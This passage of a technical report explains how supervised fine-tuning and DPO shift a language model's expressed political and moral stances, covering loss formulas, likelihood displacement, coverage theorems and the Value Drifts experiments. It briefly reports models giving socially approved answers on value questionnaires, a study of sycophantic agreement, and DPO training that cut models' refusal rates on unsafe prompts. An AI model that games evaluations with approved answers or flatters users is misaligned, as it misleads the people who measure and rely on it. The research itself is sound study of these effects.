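# How far supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation can change a language model's values and behaviour

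## What the training methods do and how a model's values are measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods for changing how an already trained language model answers. SFT gives the model example answers to imitate. DPO gives it pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains it to favour one over the other. Companies and academic groups use these methods to turn raw text predictors into assistants, but the effects can go beyond tone and format. A model may also take a different side on immigration or agree more readily with users. Researchers only partly know how large such changes can get, how much data they need and whether they persist on unfamiliar inputs, and the answers depend a good deal on how the two methods work.

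### From text predictor to assistant

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns a probability to each possible next token, and generates text one token at a time. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which continues text and doesn't reliably do anything else. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since that extends the pattern, while a fine-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

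Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how its stages have changed. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT with SFT on human demonstrations, then fitted a reward model (a second network that scores answers as human raters would), then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. By 2024 the standard open recipe was SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums. In 2026 several developers train many specialist models and merge them into one student, which writes its own answers and is trained to match the specialists' probabilities for each token.

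Nearly all of these recipes still use SFT, but DPO has become less central. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes DPO as a path to a solid model "but not to the best model", and thinks most laboratories have the engineers to use methods that could produce better models. Findings about DPO therefore describe open models better than the newest commercial ones.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one open model family that keeps the 2024 order. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on another 100 billion, deliberately including instructions and worked reasoning in the second mix. An Olmo base model has therefore already been trained on assistant-like text before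 SFT begins.

### The two losses

A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a prompt x and an example answer y, the SFT loss is:

```
L_SFT = − Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)
```

Here π_θ is the model's probability, θ stands for the weights, y_t is the answer's t-th token, and y_<t is the part of the answer before it. The sum runs over the whole answer, and training averages it over the dataset. The loss is small when the model gives every token of the example a high probability. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but with different text, a learning rate usually ten to a hundred times smaller, and a mask over the prompt so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. The formula doesn't include a worse answer for comparison. Other answers lose probability only because the example gains it, and the data don't specify which ones lose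 most.

DPO puts the worse answer in. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it as a shortcut for the older sequence of reward model and reinforcement learning. Each training example is a preference pair: one prompt with a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The loss for one pair is:

```
L_DPO = − log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)]
               − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )
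```

The symbol π_ref stands for the reference model, a frozen copy normally made at the end of SFT. Each log ratio measures how much more likely an answer has become since that copy was made. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the developer sets β (beta).

Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. The trained model starts out identical to the reference, so both log ratios are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Some steps later, the trained model gives the chosen answer −38 and the rejected one −41. The log ratios are now +2 and −3, a difference of 5, and with β at 0.1 the loss has dropped to about 0.47. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can also fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer's log-probability falls faster.

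β determines how much the model must change to reach a low loss. For σ to reach 0.95, the two log ratios must differ by about 3 when β is 1 and by about 30 when β is 0.1. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, use the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" to illustrate how they probe a model's values. Made-up training examples on that prompt could look like this:

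| Method | Answer to favour | Answer to disfavour |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | "Countries weigh jobs, safety and humanitarian duties differently, and a full stop would have costs on each count." | None |
| DPO | The same answer | "Yes, we should stop all immigration." |

The two answers in the DPO row take different positions, so a model trained on them can learn a position. If both had opposed a ban but one had been better written, the model would mostly have learned to write better. The value gap is how much the chosen and rejected answers differ in the values they express.

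### Who wrote the answers

The formulas don't specify where the answers come from. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, organise the field around this question. Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just written, and off-policy when the answers come from people, another model or an earlier version of the same model. The terms "offline" and "online" usually refer instead to whether the dataset stays fixed or keeps growing during training.

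SFT is mostly off-policy. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, counts rejection sampling as an on-policy exception, because the current model writes several answers, a reward model picks the best, and SFT trains on those. DPO varies more, depending on where its answer pairs come from. In the original procedure, the SFT model writes both answers and people then label them, so the pairs start close to on-policy and become less so as training changes the model. Developers often reuse pairs from elsewhere. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs in which two outside models wrote the answers, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen ones and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B writing the rejected ones.

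Off-policy answers can give a model examples of behaviour it would not yet produce. On-policy answers come from the model itself, so training on them can correct what it actually does.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which works with either loss. For a weight matrix W the update is:

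```
W' = W + (α/r) B A
```

Training keeps W fixed and adjusts only B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses, and α is a constant that scales the update. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, A and B hold 16 × 4096 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is about 0.8% of the original. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that even a rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters when applied across the whole 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

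The low-rank product BA is a 4096 by 4096 matrix and can alter every entry of W. Its rank limits the update to 16 independent directions but does not limit how many prompts the update affects.

### Behaviours, values and ways to measure them

A behaviour is something a model does that an observer can count, such as refusing a request or adopting a cheerful tone. A value is a measurable tendency to take one side, or to give weight to one consideration, on questions without a factual answer. Establishing that a model has a particular value takes many prompts. Bhatia and colleagues treat values as hidden positions that show only through stances, the explicit sides a model takes in particular answers. Asking whether to stop immigration draws out a stance, while asking for the current immigration rate does not.

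A model that becomes neutral on immigration after fine-tuning may have acquired a balanced position, or it may have learned to hedge on any topic, even trivial matters of taste. Testing the model on immigration alone can't distinguish the two.

The most direct way to measure a model's values is to ask it open questions, let it answer freely and classify the stance of each answer, as Bhatia and colleagues do using a second model as the classifier. This resembles ordinary use, but the result depends on the classifier and the choice of questions.

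Surveys are cheaper and allow comparison with people, but their results depend on how they are run. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave models the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, in three languages. How close the models looked to people from five countries depended on whether they reasoned before answering and on how the software picked each token. Average agreement with people could also be high even if the models' answers to different questions were not correlated in the way people's answers were.

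Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked ten basic values in eight open models, once from questionnaires and once from the probabilities the models gave to value-laden replies to everyday queries. Rankings from two versions of the same questionnaire had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order, but the correlation between questionnaire and probability rankings was only about 0.3. Among people, questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the mismatch is not simply a fault in the questionnaires. It arises partly because the items make plain what they test, and models detect this and give the socially approved answer. When the researchers reworded items to hide their purpose, the models' answers became less consistent. The probability measure is also limited because it compares a fixed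 set of replies, which may not be what the model would have written.

A third approach makes the model choose between values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values through abstract questions, then derived a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When both parts forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama-3.1-405B correlated at about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal" and "depends". When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation fell to zero or below for many models, which mostly declined to pick a side. Fine-tuning studies therefore need to keep the format the same before and after training. Even then, training may change how often a model says "depends", which would look like a change in values.

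A model faces no consequences for its choice in a written dilemma. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models chose between tasks that they then had to carry out. They chose the short version more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative. This test is closer to measuring conduct, but a preference for shorter tedious tasks is quite different from a moral priority.

None of these methods shows what a model believes. SFT trains a model to produce certain sentences, so producing them afterwards doesn't show whether anything else in the model changed. A model's actions are ambiguous too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a model moving through a grid world described in text, where the best move is always known. The model may make a bad move because it has a wrong picture of the grid, because it prefers the wrong outcome, or because its picture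 or preference didn't determine its action. To distinguish these causes, the researchers read the model's internal activations and intervened on its reasoning. Questions about immigration have no known best answer to check against. In this report, "value" is therefore best read as "expressed value".

### Three distribution gaps

A fine-tuned model can encounter three kinds of conditions that its training data lacked. The most familiar is new prompts, in which users raise topics or use phrasings that the data don't cover. Researchers test how the model handles these by asking it questions they kept out of the training data.

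Another gap arises when the training data contains answers the model would not have written itself. During SFT the model predicts each token after a stretch of someone else's text, the y_<t in the formula. In use it continues its own text, and an odd early token can lead to text unlike any training example. With DPO, a pair that compares two answers the model would never give provides little direct information about the answers it would give. A dataset's coverage is how well it represents the answers a model might give, including the best ones, and much of the theory of DPO depends on it.

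The remaining gap is a new setting. A model may be trained on single chat replies and then used with tools, where it edits files or sends messages over many steps and each step changes what it sees next. A model that recommends caution in conversation may not act cautiously when it uses tools. Testing a chat-trained model with tools usually involves all three gaps at once, so a failure alone doesn't show which gap caused it.

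### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical proofs can show what a loss rewards and what no fixed dataset could teach, but they rest on idealised assumptions. The standard derivation of DPO assumes that a single hidden score explains people's preferences. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences can be cyclic (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and can differ between annotators.

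Controlled experiments change one factor and keep the rest fixed, so they provide the best evidence about causes. They are also small. Bhatia and colleagues train models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems have, and use a simpler sequence of training stages.

Olmo 3's public checkpoints let outsiders track how a model changes through a realistic sequence of training stages. But its SFT and DPO stages use different data as well as different methods, so a change between two checkpoints can't be attributed to DPO itself unless someone retrains the stage on other data. Olmo 3 is also only one family of models from one developer.

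AI developers' own reports cover the largest models and the settings people actually use. But the developers choose which results to publish, and outsiders seldom have the data or weights to repeat the work.

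## What theory says a fixed dataset can teach

A developer who trains on a fixed dataset chooses the prompts and answers in advance and cannot adjust them as the model changes. The SFT loss is smallest when the model produces each answer as often as it appears in the data. DPO is harder to analyse because its loss depends only on how probable the model makes one answer relative to another, which leaves open where the rest of the model's probability goes. Most theorems about DPO address that question.

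### From reward to preference pairs

Rafailov and colleagues began with the goal that reinforcement learning from human feedback already had. The model should write answers with a high reward r(x, y), a number for how good answer y is for prompt x, while staying close to the reference model. It should therefore maximise:

```
E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)
```

E is the average over answers generated by the model π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the same answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when π gives more probability to answers that the reference model rarely generates. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

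The model that maximises this has a simple form:

```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

Z(x) adds up the numerator over every possible answer, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The formula follows from writing both terms of the goal as one average, which gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change the first part, and the second part is zero when π equals π*.

The solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. With β at 0.1, an answer that starts out a million times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its reward is about 1.4 higher, while with β at 1 its reward must be about 14 higher. An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

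Nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text. DPO gets around this by turning the formula inside out:

```
r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)
```

The derivation then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which an annotator prefers y_1 to y_2 with probability σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)). Both answers have the same prompt, so the two log Z(x) terms cancel. The preference probability therefore depends only on the two models' probabilities for the two answers. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability for each labelled pair.

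The cancellation reduces the computation DPO needs, but it also discards information. Adding 5 to the reward of both answers in a pair leaves the preference probability unchanged. The pairs therefore determine how two answers compare, but not how either compares with an answer that appears in no pair.

### How hard each example pushes

The gradient of a loss is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. For one DPO pair the gradient is:

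```
∇L_DPO = − β · σ( r̂_l − r̂_w ) · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]
```

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), for the rejected answer (l) or the chosen one (w). Training steps against the gradient, which cancels the leading minus sign, so each step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) scales this push. At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. In the earlier numerical example, where the log ratios differed by 5 and β was 0.1, the weight is 0.38. At a difference of 30, it is about 0.05. If training on other pairs has given the rejected answer the higher implicit reward, the weight is above one half. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

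The weight DPO gives each preference pair depends on how much the relative probability of the two answers has changed since the reference model was frozen, not on what it was then. The weight starts at one half whether the model initially gives the chosen answer a thousand times the probability of the rejected one or a thousandth of it.

SFT works differently. Suppose a whole answer is one choice among a few options, and the model has a raw score for each option that it converts into a probability. Averaged over the dataset, the gradient of the SFT loss on an option's score is:

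```
(model's probability of the option) − (option's share of the data)
```

SFT's push on the model is zero only when the model takes each side as often as the data does. If a model takes one side 5% of the time and every training example takes that side, the push on that side's score has strength 0.95. If the model already takes that side 35% of the time, the strength is 0.65. SFT therefore pushes harder the further the model is from the data. If training runs to completion, the starting point affects how long it takes but not the final result. Real training often stops earlier, so in practice the starting point affects the result too.

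### Why the starting probability matters

Take a model that answers a question about immigration neutrally 60% of the time, supports immigration 35% of the time and opposes it 5% of the time. Support leads opposition by 7 to 1. A developer trains it with DPO on pairs of one supporting and one opposing answer until the log-odds of chosen over rejected have risen by 2 nats. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so 2 nats multiply the odds by e², or about 7.4.)

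If the supporting answers are the chosen ones, training raises the odds of support over opposition from a mild lean of 7 to 1 to about 52 to 1, which makes the model's answers almost uniform. If the opposing answers are chosen instead, the same amount of training only brings the odds to even.

The pairs contain no information about the neutral share, so the table shows the percentages under two assumptions. In the first, the neutral share stays at 60%. In the second, the neutral answer's raw score stays fixed while the chosen answer's score rises by 1 and the rejected answer's score falls by 1.

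| Case | Neutral | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% |
| Support chosen, neutral share fixed | 60.0% | 39.2% | 0.8% |
| Support chosen, neutral score fixed | 38.2% | 60.6% | 1.2% |
| Oppose chosen, neutral share fixed | 60.0% | 19.5% | 20.5% |
| Oppose chosen, neutral score fixed | 69.4% | 14.9% | 15.7% |

The two "support chosen" rows have the same DPO loss, although a user would see a mostly neutral model in one and a mostly supportive model in the other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result. If a model minimises the DPO loss, scaling the probabilities of all the answers in the data by a common factor and distributing the remaining probability among the other answers in any way gives another model that minimises it. A model that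 is neutral 99% of the time would have a loss as low as any row in the table.

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives an update rule for gradient descent, assuming that training on one answer hardly affects the raw scores of others. Under this rule, the probability of an answer that appears in no pair still changes, because probabilities have to sum to 1. When the chosen side is already the likelier one, its growth takes probability from the neutral answers. When the chosen side is the less likely one, the other side loses more probability than the chosen side gains, and the neutral answers gain the difference. The "neutral score fixed" rows show both effects. Training a model to oppose immigration could thus make it more neutral at first.

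How long the starting point matters depends on β and on how one-sided the labels are. If annotators prefer the opposing answer 88% of the time and β is 1, the optimum is a shift of 2 nats, and the model stops at an even split however long training lasts. With the same annotators and β at 0.1, the optimum is a shift of 20 nats, which multiplies the odds by almost 500 million and makes the starting ratio negligible. If every label favours the same answer, there is no finite optimum, and the odds keep growing until the developer stops training. Developers commonly set β at 0.1 or below and stop early, so short training often does more than the penalty to keep the model near its starting point. The value drifts that Bhatia and colleagues measured in real models are consistent with a preference stage whose effect depends on the model SFT produced.

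Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reached a similar formula without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. If the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the model that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to:

```
π_ref(y|x) · [ π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) ]^(1/β)
```

How far DPO shifts a stance therefore depends on the value gap. Suppose 30% of chosen answers and 10% of rejected answers oppose immigration, and the answers within each stance are otherwise alike. The ratio is 3, and with β at 0.5 the weight on opposition grows ninefold. If opposition is equally common in both columns, the ratio is 1 and DPO does not push the model to change that stance, even if every chosen answer opposes immigration. SFT on the same chosen answers would teach the model to oppose it. The independence assumption is strong because annotators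 usually compare two answers to the same prompt, and those answers often resemble each other.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers both start with a probability of 0.20, and DPO takes them to 0.10 and 0.01. The log-probability of the chosen answer has fallen by 0.7 nats and that of the rejected answer by 3.0, so the margin has widened by 2.3 nats and the loss has gone down. The combined probability of the two answers has fallen from 0.40 to 0.11, and the missing 0.29 has moved to answers that nobody labelled.

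Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They call it benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse, for example opposite in meaning. To find out how simple a case can produce it, they used prompts that gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed, with one-token answers. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts.

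| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Earlier explanations relied on limited model capacity or interference between many examples, but neither can account for a failure with one prompt and one-token responses.

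Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the geometry of the model's last layer. The model represents the text so far as a vector, and a token's score is the inner product of that vector with the token's own. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction "chosen token minus rejected token", which raises the score of every token whose vector points the same way. In a made-up one-dimensional example, "Yes" is at +1 on a scale of agreement, "No" is at −1 and "Never" is at −1.5. If "No" is the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one, the difference is +0.5, so DPO moves the text towards agreement. When the text's value on this scale rises by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 1.5, that of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the label required, but "Yes" has become more likely relative to both.

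For longer answers, the theory predicts more displacement when the model's internal representations of the two answers are similar. The researchers measured this similarity with a score called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) and tested the prediction by training on groups of 512 pairs from public preference datasets. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the falls.

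The proofs treat each internal representation as a parameter that training can set directly, whereas in a real network all representations are computed from shared weights. They also assume very small training steps. The match between the score and measured displacement suggests that the proofs capture the main cause despite these simplifications. But the theory can't predict in general which answers will gain probability, or therefore whether displacement will be benign.

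Displacement can do damage, as a test on refusals shows. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model with DPO on the pairs. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. Both models had already refused most of the prompts before training, so more than 70% of the pairs set one refusal against another. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another made refusals in general less probable. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answer also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. The researchers think that displacement is often benign in ordinary use, since DPO has improved many models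 there. The danger is greatest when the two answers are alike in the behaviour the developer wants to teach.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a second source of drift, a "squeezing effect" in which lowering an answer's probability concentrates probability on whatever was already most likely. Because of how the model converts scores to probabilities, lowering one token's log-probability raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so an option at 70% gets nearly three times the boost of an option at 25%. When the two answers are single tokens after the same prompt, raising the chosen token's log-probability cancels this effect. The cancellation no longer holds once two longer answers diverge, because their tokens then follow different texts. The effect is stronger when the rejected answer is already improbable, as it usually is late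 in DPO training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same concentration in Pythia-410M, a small open model, with the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers both declining. A model that gives neutral answers 60% of the time could therefore become more neutral after training on pairs that contain no neutral answer.

### What coverage can guarantee

The results on displacement concern how the model changes during training. Other theoretical work concerns how good the finished model must be if it has fitted the data well. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that such a guarantee for DPO requires global coverage. In their setting, the reference model writes the training answers. Global coverage means that, for some number C, no model that training could produce makes any answer more than C times as likely as the reference model does.

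The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a bounded true reward. It also assumes that the DPO model's implicit reward is close to the true reward, on average, over answers generated by the reference model. Without global coverage, a model can meet this accuracy condition and still be infinitely bad on the original goal.

The proof uses three possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives only the first two, and the ideal model would give them 60% and 40% of the time. If a DPO model's implicit reward is 0.1 too low on both, and β is 0.1, both probabilities are multiplied by 1/e, or about 0.37. They drop to 22% and 15%, and the third answer gets the remaining 63%. The DPO loss doesn't change, because both probabilities fell by the same factor. But the KL penalty in the original objective is infinite, because the model now often gives an answer that the reference model never gives.

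With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best model is at most a constant times C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward. Online reinforcement learning has a similar bound but needs less coverage. If the reward model's outputs stay between −R′ and R′, the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β, so the data only have to cover models within that distance. Reinforcement learning applies its penalty to the model's own samples, so it would penalise the third answer if the model began to write it, whereas DPO computes its log ratios only on the answers in the dataset.

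These theorems are weaker guides to real networks than they may seem. The failure result shows that a bad model can fit the data, but not that gradient descent would find it. C is finite because language models give every text a positive probability, but it is enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a reference probability of 10^−500 or less. C is then at least 10^500, which makes the guarantee true but useless. The bound for reinforcement learning can also be loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, it allows a divergence of 20 nats, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage number within such a range can grow exponentially.

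An experiment by Song and colleagues supports the argument in practice. They added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the model's own newly generated answers, and used no new labels. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 and raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the comparison summaries from 44% to 50%. The penalty should have made little difference if the preference pairs had been enough to keep the model close to the reference model.

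### Answers that no pair contains

According to a theorem by Pan and colleagues, if a good answer never appears in the preference data, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. DPO could then never make that answer more likely. Kim, Bai and colleagues have nearly the same theorem, and add that an answer that does appear gains probability when it wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies, and loses probability when it wins less often.

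The first claim cannot hold literally for a language model. The proof updates each answer's log ratio independently, without rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 and without any shared weights. In the displacement example above, 0.29 of the probability went to answers outside the data. The theorem does establish that the DPO loss contains no term that favours an answer missing from the data. Such an answer can gain probability only because normalisation or shared weights connect it to answers in the data.

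Kim, Bai and colleagues observed such a connection when they trained on a single pair. The chosen answer became more likely and the rejected answer less likely. Unrelated answers barely changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. The researchers suggest that with many pairs, these side effects add up and can outweigh the intended increase in the likelihood of the chosen answers, which would make them another cause of likelihood displacement.

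Connections of this kind can also lead DPO to favour an answer better than any in its data. Song and colleagues give an example with three answers described by two features. The first answer has only feature A, the third has only feature B, and the second has half of each. The data compare only the first two answers. If B is worth more than A, the second answer tends to win, the model learns to favour B, and the third answer gains the most although no annotator saw it. With rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the second answer falls from 33% to about 1% and the third rises to 99%. (The paper prints the two feature weights in the opposite order, which would make the unseen answer the worst of the three, but the argument works once they are swapped.) The fall in the chosen answer's probability is a good sign here, because a better answer has replaced it.

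They then simulated 100 answers with 16 features and drew 10,000 comparisons from half of the answers, leaving out the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the unseen best answer while lowering that of the preferred answers in the data. In a second simulation, the answers shared no features, so a comparison between two of them carried no information about a third. DPO still raised the average probability of the unseen answers, but the increase did not depend on how good they were.

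Different answers share many features in a real language model, which makes it closer to the first simulation, but nobody chooses those features. Pairs that always favour mild support for a policy over neutrality may teach the model that "more supportive is better" and so promote strong support, which no annotator approved. They may instead teach it a calm tone without changing its stance. We cannot predict from the theory which will happen without knowing how the particular model represents its answers.

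### Better answers and fresh answers

If a dataset can teach little directly about answers it lacks, a developer can add better answers. Pan and colleagues tested whether the quality of the chosen or the rejected answers matters more, using an 8-billion-parameter model and five answers of graded quality for each prompt. They scored the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline model's. On their larger dataset, improving the chosen answers from low to best quality, with the worst answers always rejected, raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. Varying the rejected answers, with the best answers always chosen, moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. When they kept the chosen answers identical and changed only the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, the score moved by about one point.

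These scores measure general quality, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to values. By the paper's formula, the rejected answers matter a lot when the difference in stance between the chosen and rejected answers depends on them. Replacing a poor rejected answer with a worse one may change little. But if the chosen answer supports immigration, replacing a rejected answer that opposes it with one that also supports it can remove the difference that would have taught the model that stance.

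Their theory also shows that DPO becomes close to SFT when the chosen answers are fixed and the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. Averaged over a model's own answers, the gradient of their log-probability is zero, because they cannot all become more likely at once. The rejected answers therefore have no effect on average at the start of training, when every weight is one half. For small β, the DPO gradient is roughly that of SFT on the chosen answers, with a mild pull back to the reference model. In the experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and further SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8, up from 12.7 before either. Much of the difference between the two methods thus depends on which model generates the rejected answers.

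The theoretical case is stronger for refreshing both the chosen and rejected answers. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared a learner that only has answers from the starting model with an on-policy learner, which writes and labels a new batch after each update. Each update moves the on-policy learner closer to the ideal model, so its next batch contains more of the answers worth comparing. To reach an error of ε, the number of pairs needed is proportional to 1/ε² for the fixed-data learner in the worst case, and to log(1/ε) for the on-policy learner. At an error of 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and about 4.6, each multiplied by a similar coverage term.

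The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, labels that follow the true preferences, batches above a minimum size and a model whose scores are a linear function of known features. It does not cover a network that learns its own features. Under the theorem, learning from fixed data is slow, but the error still shrinks as pairs accumulate. The lower bound applies to answers sampled from the starting model. If another model or a person wrote the answers, the relevant coverage is that writer's, which may be better. Kim, Yun and colleagues construct a sampling plan, computed before training, that reaches the target in two rounds. Choosing the answers well can therefore make up for much of the disadvantage of a fixed dataset.

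Kim, Bai and colleagues studied a simpler way to improve a batch, which is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward as a candidate. They analysed a model whose answers are single numbers scattered around a prediction. In this model, selecting the best of several answers strengthens the training signal when the prediction is far off and can weaken it when the prediction is nearly right. When they tried repeated selection on an 8-billion-parameter language model, two rounds beat ordinary DPO in 58.6% of comparisons, a much smaller advantage than one might expect from the theory of exponential speed-ups.

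Training on answers the model has just written does not prevent displacement either. Llama's refusal rate fell by more than half after training on such pairs. They failed because a model that mostly refuses will mostly write pairs of two refusals. A pair can teach a stance only if its answers differ on that stance, and a model that rarely departs from its usual stance seldom writes such a pair unaided.

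## Experiments that track values through SFT and preference training

How much DPO changes a model's values depends on how often the paired answers in real datasets take different stances. Bhatia and colleagues examined this in *Value Drifts*, published in October 2025. They saved copies of several models during SFT and preference training, put the same political and moral questions to each copy, and recorded how the stances in the answers changed from one copy to the next. They then built a dataset whose paired answers took opposite sides, to test whether preference training on such pairs could change a model's values.

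### Measuring a change of stance

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 value-related prompts from people in 75 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the prompts as plain questions. The researchers grouped these by meaning and picked 11 topics on which people's values clearly differ, including immigration, abortion, climate action, the death penalty and religion. They drew 50 questions at random from each topic, for a total of 550.

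The model under test answers in its own words. GPT-4o then reads the question, the answer and the name of the topic, and judges whether the answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. "Neutral" covers both balanced answers and answers that avoid taking a stance. For topic T, the model's score for stance s is an average over the topic's questions x and the model's answers y:

```
P_θ(s | T) = average over x and y of c(s | x, y, T)
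```

Here c is the probability the classifier gives to stance s. Drift magnitude is the difference in this score between two points in training:

```
M(s, T) = P_after(s | T) − P_before(s | T)
```

A magnitude of +0.38 for neutrality means the neutral share rose by 38 percentage points. The magnitudes for the three stances add to zero, apart from rounding. Drift time is roughly the fraction of a training stage that passes before most of the change in a stance's share has occurred.

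The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 of the answers, and it chose the same label as GPT-4o 93% of the time. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one classifier's quirks, but both models could make the same errors, especially where the topic name makes the label unclear. The classifier has to decide whether an answer "supports" racism, or "supports" elections and politics, and neither label has an obvious meaning for an answer on a subject such as voter turnout. The labels are clearer for immigration and abortion.

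### Two SFT datasets with different results

The study used the 3- and 8-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3 and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3. Every training stage updated all the weights, without low-rank adapters. Each base model made three passes over one of two SFT datasets. WildChat consists of logged conversations between real users and ChatGPT, and its English portion provided 255,751 training examples. Alpaca provided 46,801, each an instruction and answer that an older OpenAI model generated from a starting set of 175 human-written examples.

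The changes for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three topics were:

| Topic | SFT data | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
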